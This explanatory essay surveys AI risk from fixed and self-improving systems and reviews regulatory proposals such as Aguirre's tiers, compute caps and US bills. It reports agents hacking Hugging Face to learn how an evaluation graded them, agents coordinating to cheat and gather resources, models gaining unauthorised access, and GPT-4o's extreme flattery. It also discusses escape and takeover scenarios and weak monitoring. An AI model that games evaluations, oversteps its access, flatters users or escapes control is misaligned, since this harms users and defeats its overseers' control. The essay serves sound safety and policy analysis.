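A system can also cause harm that nobody intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

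Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious, so it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was checking.

Rare errors matter because a fixed model can serve millions of people at once. A fault that occurs once in a million requests will occur about 1,000 times in a billion. Transformer gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered users to an extreme degree and may have played a significant role in several suicides.

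Developers can keep such errors rare if they have enough time and a limited task. According to Skorburg's *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), Waymo's self-driving taxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo worked on the technology for over a decade before opening the fully driverless service to the public, and it first deployed its taxis in suburbs with good weather and simple roads. Companies have released language-model agents with much less evidence that they are reliable.

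Skorburg thinks this unreliability currently protects people from an AI takeover. A plan with 500 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, would work less than 1 per cent of the time if the agent couldn't recover from its mistakes. But agents can often recover, and GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes suggest that the protection won't last. More reliable agents will make fewer harmful errors, but they will also be better at carrying out harmful plans.

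### Could an AI be deadly before it improves itself?

Some incidents in 2026 looked more like agents pursuing goals nobody had set than like errors. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds that agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In September, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

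None of this was a catastrophe. Soares had argued years earlier, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, that a catastrophe might not require self-improvement. The first AGI might have a mind so complex and messy that it would find it easier to invent a technology that could kill everyone than to understand itself well enough to improve. He thought the big change in outlook over the previous decade was that people might stumble into building such a system.

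Soares compares the level of ability needed to cause a catastrophe with the level needed for self-improvement. He shows that nobody should assume the level needed for catastrophe is higher, but not that it is lower. People, for example, can build very dangerous weapons but can't redesign their own brains.

David Udell's *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* applies this to a world in which AI stays near human level for a long time. Some people expect such AI to help fairly safely with alignment research. Udell compares it to a large colony of human minds running as software. The minds could run quickly and in many copies, and they would all have the same values, which might make them extraordinarily good at cooperating. Udell guesses that they could develop the technology to kill everyone if they took control of their servers and had enough computing power for many fast copies. Running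 those copies might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor, so an escape could be fatal even if the AI never got any smarter.

One commenter objected that Udell had not assumed human-level AI, because a huge number of fast, perfectly coordinated minds is already a superintelligence. The commenter added that early human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person. The criticism of the label is fair, but slow, scarce minds now look unlikely. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers, and at a fiftieth of that speed they would still be equivalent to 400,000. A better objection is that Udell relies on virtual laboratories, since fast thinking may not help much if the technology needs physical experiments.

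### Katja Grace's counterarguments

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects reasons to doubt that superhuman AI would be so dangerous, several of which concern goals. A system can reliably bring something about without looking for every possible way to achieve it. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house using a vast set of fixed reactions, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. This robot would have no tendency to invent strange new ways to tidy the house. Even a system that does plan may have goals only for the near future, which would give it little reason to spend years gathering power.

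An AI's values might also be close enough to human values to avoid disaster, since people's values differ too. Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that trained systems rarely make that kind of mistake. An image model trained on many faces almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory may. Grace acknowledges an important exception for systems that only appear to share their trainers' goals until they are free to act on their own.

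Another counterargument is that one somewhat superhuman mind should not be able to outdo a whole society, because people are powerful mostly through sharing knowledge and working together. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

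This is a good answer to worries about a single clever machine, but a weaker one to Udell, whose AI runs as a large society of copies. Grace grants that an entity as large as a society could achieve what a society can. Grace and Udell therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much depends on whether an escaped system could get enough computing power to run that many copies.

Parts of Grace's list have held up better than others. In one of its hopeful scenarios, most customers want systems that transform an input without trying to bring anything about, and companies build them easily. Companies now sell agents, and some of these agents have behaved in ways their developers did not intend. But agents that hack a company to get a better grade are still a long way from trying to control everything, and no incident so far shows that agents have goals that extend over years.

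### Safe because it is limited

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

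An argument that relies on limited capability gets weaker with every better model. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having dangerous goals, a 1 per cent chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards that would fail half the time. If these are independent, the risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. If the next model's chance of being capable enough is 50 per cent, the risk rises to 1 in 40 even though its goals are no worse. To bring it back to 1 in 2,000, better alignment and safeguards would together have to cut the other two factors fiftyfold. The numbers are invented, and the real problem may be worse because a more capable model may also be better at getting around safeguards.

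It is also getting harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low in February to low in August.

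### Helping to build a successor

A fixed system can also be dangerous because of what it helps people build, even if it does only part of the work, like the theorem prover in a self-improving loop. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research. METR had also assessed Anthropic's July models in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

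So far people have decided to build each successor. A sufficiently capable agent might decide to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib argues that it might have good reason not to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the usual argument about AI and people to AI and its own successors:

1. People have reason to worry about building a more capable AI because they can't ensure that it will share their goals.
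2. An AI that builds a more capable AI has the same problem. In Salib's example, a system for making paper clips builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the stronger one starts taking apart the hardware that the original runs on.
3. Rewriting its own code doesn't avoid the problem, because the rewritten system may end up with different goals.
4. Recognising this danger is easier than improving AI, and improving AI is easier than aligning it. Most people can follow the argument, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.
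5. An AI will therefore probably recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and will hold back until it has solved alignment.

Salib predicts that progress would pause near human level, at least if AI systems had their way.

Readers of an early version objected that some improvements carry little or no such risk. An AI could move to faster processors, add memory, connect itself to a calculator or train narrow systems as tools, all without changing its goals. Each safe step might also make it better at judging the next one. Salib answered that the safe changes would probably bring smaller gains, and that even running more copies could create rivals. But small gains can add up, and Udell's scenario requires only more and faster copies. The readers' objection therefore seems to refute the prediction of a long pause, though an AI would still have good reason to avoid drastic changes to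 itself.

Salib's argument also applies only when an AI makes the decision and has goals to protect. When an AI company assigns its model to work on the next one, the company makes the decision. In a loop of narrow components, it may be that no component represents its own goals, in which case none has a reason to stop. Salib accepts that a narrow system built for self-improvement might be extremely good at it without recognising any danger, and considers that possibility extremely dangerous.

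Even if Salib is right about self-improvement, AI could still cause harm in other ways. His examples include hacking, deception and control of weapons, which an AI might attempt without improving itself, and bioterrorism, which people might use an AI to carry out. He thinks regulators should pay more attention to these risks if self-improvement is less likely than most people assume.

### When a fixed system can be benign

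A superhuman system that doesn't improve itself can be benign both in itself and in use if it meets four conditions:

- **It has no dangerous goals, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on its being weak.** A chess program meets this condition because it can't do anything except play. A predictor without goals would meet it too, if its training worked. Nobody can yet show it for a capable general agent. As Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests.
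- **It doesn't give attackers a step they lack, or its operators can control who uses it.** For a hazardous design model, this includes keeping its weights secure.
- **People can catch its mistakes before the damage is severe or permanent.** Limited areas of use and gradual releases help, as they did with self-driving taxis. So does a fallback that doesn't have the same faults as the system itself.
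- **People control what it becomes part of.** If its work goes into building other AI systems, somebody has to test each successor and be able to reject it.

A system can stop meeting these conditions even if nobody changes its weights. A better scaffold can make the same model far more capable, as it did for some of the self-editing coding agents. A biological tool that was of little use to attackers when it was released may become hazardous once other tools can do the remaining steps. Operators can restrict access to a system they run themselves, but they can't withdraw weights they have already published.

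Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection on their website, that systems narrow enough to be safe are too weak to prevent others from building dangerous ones. One of their examples is an AI that only produces mathematical proofs for a trusted program to check. Such a system might well be safe, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would stop a reckless developer. This is a good objection to relying on narrow AI to protect the world from other AI, but not to using it for mathematics, driving or finding the shapes of proteins.

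## Rules that permit narrow AI and restrict AI that builds AI

Lawmakers who want to keep useful AI but prevent runaway improvement can limit what one component can do, which abilities a system combines, how much computing power it uses, or the improvement loop itself. A loop made up of a code writer, a theorem prover, a chip designer and a test runner might comply with any limit on a single component's abilities, because all four components are narrow. If they were small, they might comply with a limit on computing power too. A ban on AI that improves AI would stop the code writer, but it would also stop a great deal of ordinary programming.

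### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI and superintelligence but allow what he calls Tool AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI by three properties and argues that the worst dangers arise when one system has all of them:

- **Autonomy.** The system carries out tasks of many steps without much human oversight, or people could easily make it do so.
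- **Generality.** It handles tasks that nobody trained it for and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence.** It matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A self-driving car has the first property, GPT-4 had the second and AlphaFold has the third. The rules get stricter as the properties add up:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
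| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Safety case with guarantees, including a permanent kill switch |
| 4 | Over a computing cap | Forbidden unless countries agree to lift the cap | The same |

Under Tier 3, a developer could still build such a system by showing that it was safe, but Aguirre thinks nobody can do that at present. He would also make developers of these systems strictly liable, so that they pay for any harm even if nobody can show that they were careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive.

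The definition of autonomy is broader than it seems. LawZero's Predictor only answers questions, but a short program can turn it into an agent, so a strict regulator could put it in tier 3 with the agents it is supposed to make safer. Aguirre wrote the rule as a barrier to future systems, but it would probably also put the best general agents that companies already sell in tier 3, since they work for hours at an expert level on many kinds of task.

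Narrow systems can also be hazardous. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with which Aguirre is affiliated, uses a similar scheme and puts AlphaFold in tier 1. An AI system expert only in virology would also be in tier 1. Aguirre therefore suggests moving such a system up a tier even if it is narrow and passive.

### The computing caps

Aguirre's caps start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ a second. He equates 10¹⁸ operations a second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed cap is equivalent to about 100,000 of them. A cluster running at the speed cap would reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. No model had reached the training cap by March 2025, though some have probably passed it since.

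Chips are easier to control than software because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Aguirre suggests building controls into the chips. For example, a chip might need regular permission to keep working, or might connect only to approved chips. A monitoring station could also check roughly where a chip is. If the chip returns a signed message to the station within a millisecond, it can't be more than 150 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light.

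Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so a hazardous biological tool could be far below the cap. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap. If they improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years a run of 10²⁷ operations can achieve what once took 27 times as many. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but if AI research accelerated, they would have to lower it faster.

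### When every part complies

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe, so Aguirre counts all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every model involved. If ten models each took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, each is well below the cap of 10²⁷, but an answer that draws on all ten counts as 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twice the limit. The total for a small model that learned from a large one includes the large one's total.

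The accounting has two gaps that matter for recursive improvement. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed what goes into the next step, so a laboratory whose staff rework the training data for each generation might be able to restart the count every time. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people examine and discard. That is sensible if the aim is to limit how powerful one model gets, but the training cap then doesn't limit how many experiments a laboratory can run to find a better design.

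Small components can also stay below the cap when their computation is added together. If the four components in the loop took 10²⁴ operations each, their total wouldn't even reach the reporting threshold. A regulator would then have to apply the three-property test to the whole system. Aguirre favours composed systems as long as people can understand and control the whole, and cites Drexler's services as a model. A composed system that is general and expert would be in tier 2 if people made the important decisions. If the company removed those people, the system would move to tier 3, although no component had changed.

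A loop that only improved AI could stay in tier 2 even with no people involved, because it would be autonomous and expert but not general. That seems too lenient, since the next system it builds might be in tier 3. Aguirre says in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid systems that can autonomously improve themselves. But no component of this loop improves itself, so the ban would cover the loop only if the law treated its four components as one system.

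### A ban on the loop

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, proposes a direct restriction on AI that builds AI. One of the plan's conditions is that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly systems that people did not write directly. Its other conditions concern AI that can break out of its environment, AI without known bounds on what it will do, and AI with too much general intelligence. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build international institutions that can maintain the ban, and then develop a proper science of controllable AI.

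Unlike a cap on computing power, this condition applies to small loops as well as large ones, however narrow their parts are. It would cover AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini. Read literally, it would also cover an agent that fixes a bug in a training program, and most of the code that leading laboratories now produce.

starship006 (2024), in *Critique of The Narrow Path*, objected that the plan's conditions were costly and that the measures to achieve them would probably be unpopular. A commenter on the plan's announcement added that a version mild enough to pass might be too weak to be useful. The objection has become stronger since 2024, because companies would now have to give up tools that they use every day. But the case for the ban has also become stronger, since AI now does much more of the work. Aguirre endorses the plan, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

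### Bills in the United States

In 2026, American politicians proposed several versions of these limits. None of the following was law by early December:

- **A federal ban on the loop.** Congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, adds that staff who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.
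- **A federal limit on capability.** Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that people can't fully control, according to Sanders's Senate office. MeriTalk reports that courts could dissolve companies that broke the law, and that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.
- **Federal monitoring.** A bipartisan House bill would have the standards agency NIST track how well models can do AI research by themselves, as described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026).
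- **State limits on the loop.** On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A separate bill, SB 27, would slow the loop instead of stopping it.

SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a state office would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent reviewers would verify monthly safety reports. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes another provision, which would make laboratories wait before using a new model for AI research.

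Requiring a delay before each new model helps to build the next may be better than limiting the share of computing power used for automated research. Under such a limit, a laboratory that doubles its chips can still double its automated research. If each round of development takes six months and the law adds three, ten rounds take seven and a half years instead of five. The delay also gives people time to test each model before it helps to build the next.

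Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, endorses SB 27. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Congress might override SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal act that would block state rules on AI model development for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it.

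### What the companies' own thresholds trigger

The leading laboratories have written policies that set thresholds for AI research ability. In their 2025 versions, the thresholds were roughly these:

| Company | Lower threshold and response | Higher threshold and response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Stronger security | AI research is fully automatic, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Stop development until adequate safeguards exist |
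| Anthropic | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Stronger security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable | Two years of progress take one. Still stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress. Stronger security | The model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost. Still stronger security |

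These thresholds can apply to a composed system, because several of them measure how fast research goes rather than how the AI is built. But the companies set them at very different levels. A laboratory improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic is, would be at Anthropic's higher threshold but well below OpenAI's fivefold one. The usual response, better security, makes a model harder to steal but doesn't slow down a self-improvement loop inside the company.

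A company can also change its policy. Anthropic once promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Doubling the pace of research remains a threshold, but it limits the company much less without the old promise.

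### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's conditions

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the safeguards now in place. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also writes safety cases and reviews models before staff can use them and again before release.

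A leading company can stop its most important work for eleven days and then resume it, but this is weak evidence that companies could keep up a year-long pause. The company also paused because of a containment failure, not the pace of research. An automated research loop could run at full speed inside a sealed system without causing such a failure.

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Nolan reports that some observers doubted Anthropic's motives because it had filed confidential paperwork for a share offering the week before.

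Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is more hopeful, and proposes that the United States and China audit each other's data centres and chip factories so that each can be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips are at sites it can inspect.

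The remaining 1.5 per cent of chips could still matter. If a country had 10 million chips as powerful as the H100, 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough to exceed Aguirre's cap on running speed. But the owners would have to connect and power the hidden chips without anyone noticing, so the scheme would still make cheating much harder.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often say that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by starting recursive self-improvement but all would be better off if none did. Conitzer (2026) tests this claim in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes an expected damage of r to both players. If both start, each suffers an expected damage of 2r.

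With r = 3/4, the results are as follows, with A's result first:

| | B starts | B doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A doesn't start** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A loses 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by starting in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both start and lose 1/2 when they could both have held back and lost nothing.

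In general, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so a selfish player starts if r is below 1. If both start, each player's result changes by 1 − 2r, which is a loss if r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. At r = 1/4, both players start and are better off. At r = 3/2, starting harms the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

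The result changes if a second attempt at recursive self-improvement adds no risk, perhaps because such attempts either always end in disaster or never do. The damage is then r whether one player starts or both do, and the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. If r is below 1, both players start and both gain. If r is 3/2, each should hold back if the other does but start if the other starts, because starting then brings the benefit and adds no damage.

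Conitzer compares this with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks habit could lead people into this situation, since companies have always pressed ahead with weaker AI and expect each other to continue.

The two games call for different rules. In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 3/4, a promise isn't enough, because each player gains 1/4 by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1/4 would remove the temptation. In the candle game, reassurance could be enough. With r = 3/2, a player who starts always gets −1/2, while one who holds back gets −3/2 if the other starts and 0 otherwise. If p is the chance that the other starts, starting is better when

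−1/2 > −(3/2)p,

or when p is above 1/3. Inspections that brought each side's suspicion below one in three would therefore make it sensible for both to hold back, even without a penalty. This is a good argument for building verification early.

The model leaves out a lot. It gives both players the same r, but real companies disagree about the risk. A company that believed r was 1/4 would start whatever the others did. Conitzer also notes that there may be no single moment that counts as starting unless people create one by agreeing on a clear red line.

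### What the limits would cost

Aguirre admits that his limits would delay cures for diseases, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that specialised tools would still help human scientists a great deal, and that people can build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely. People who die in the meantime would not benefit from AGI built later.

How large the danger must be to justify the limits depends roughly on how many deaths they would fail to prevent. If they delayed a cure by five years for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, 3 million more people would die. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the limits would make up for this if they reduced the chance of human extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. If they delayed an end to all 60 million deaths a year by five years, they would have to reduce it by nearly 4 percentage points. People who expect narrow tools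 to deliver most of the benefits can therefore support limits even if they think the danger is small, while those who expect only superintelligence to deliver them would need to think the danger is much larger.

A broad ban on AI improving AI would also stop some safety research. Chen and colleagues tested agents that reduced deception in small models by finding better ways to train them. An exception for safety work would help, but a better training method can often make a model more capable as well as safer.

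Limits on recursive self-improvement also do not prevent a fixed model from helping someone make a weapon, which is one of the risks Salib wants regulators to pay more attention to.

### Telling AI research from other software work

A ban or cap on automated AI research needs a definition of it. In October 2026, Conitzer attended a meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon found that its members meant different things by the term. If the term covers any process in which AI does some steps and people do the rest, recursive self-improvement is already happening. If people only have to approve each step, they might keep approving work they no longer understand.

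It is often impossible to tell from code alone whether it counts as AI research. A faster program for multiplying matrices can help to train a language model, forecast the weather or draw a computer game. Suppose 30 per cent of a laboratory's agents write training code, 20 per cent work on products, and 50 per cent maintain tools that both groups use. AI research then accounts for anything from 30 to 80 per cent of the agents' work, depending on how the laboratory counts the tools. If the law set a limit of 40 per cent, the laboratory could be below the limit or at twice the limit. It could also buy improvements from a small company that the law doesn't cover.

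A rule could specify which models may work on which computers, so regulators wouldn't have to decide what each piece of code was for. For example, they could forbid a new model from changing anything on a laboratory's large training clusters until it had passed its tests, and check the access records for violations. The model could still write improvements elsewhere for people to copy to the clusters, but a person would at least have to decide to use each one.
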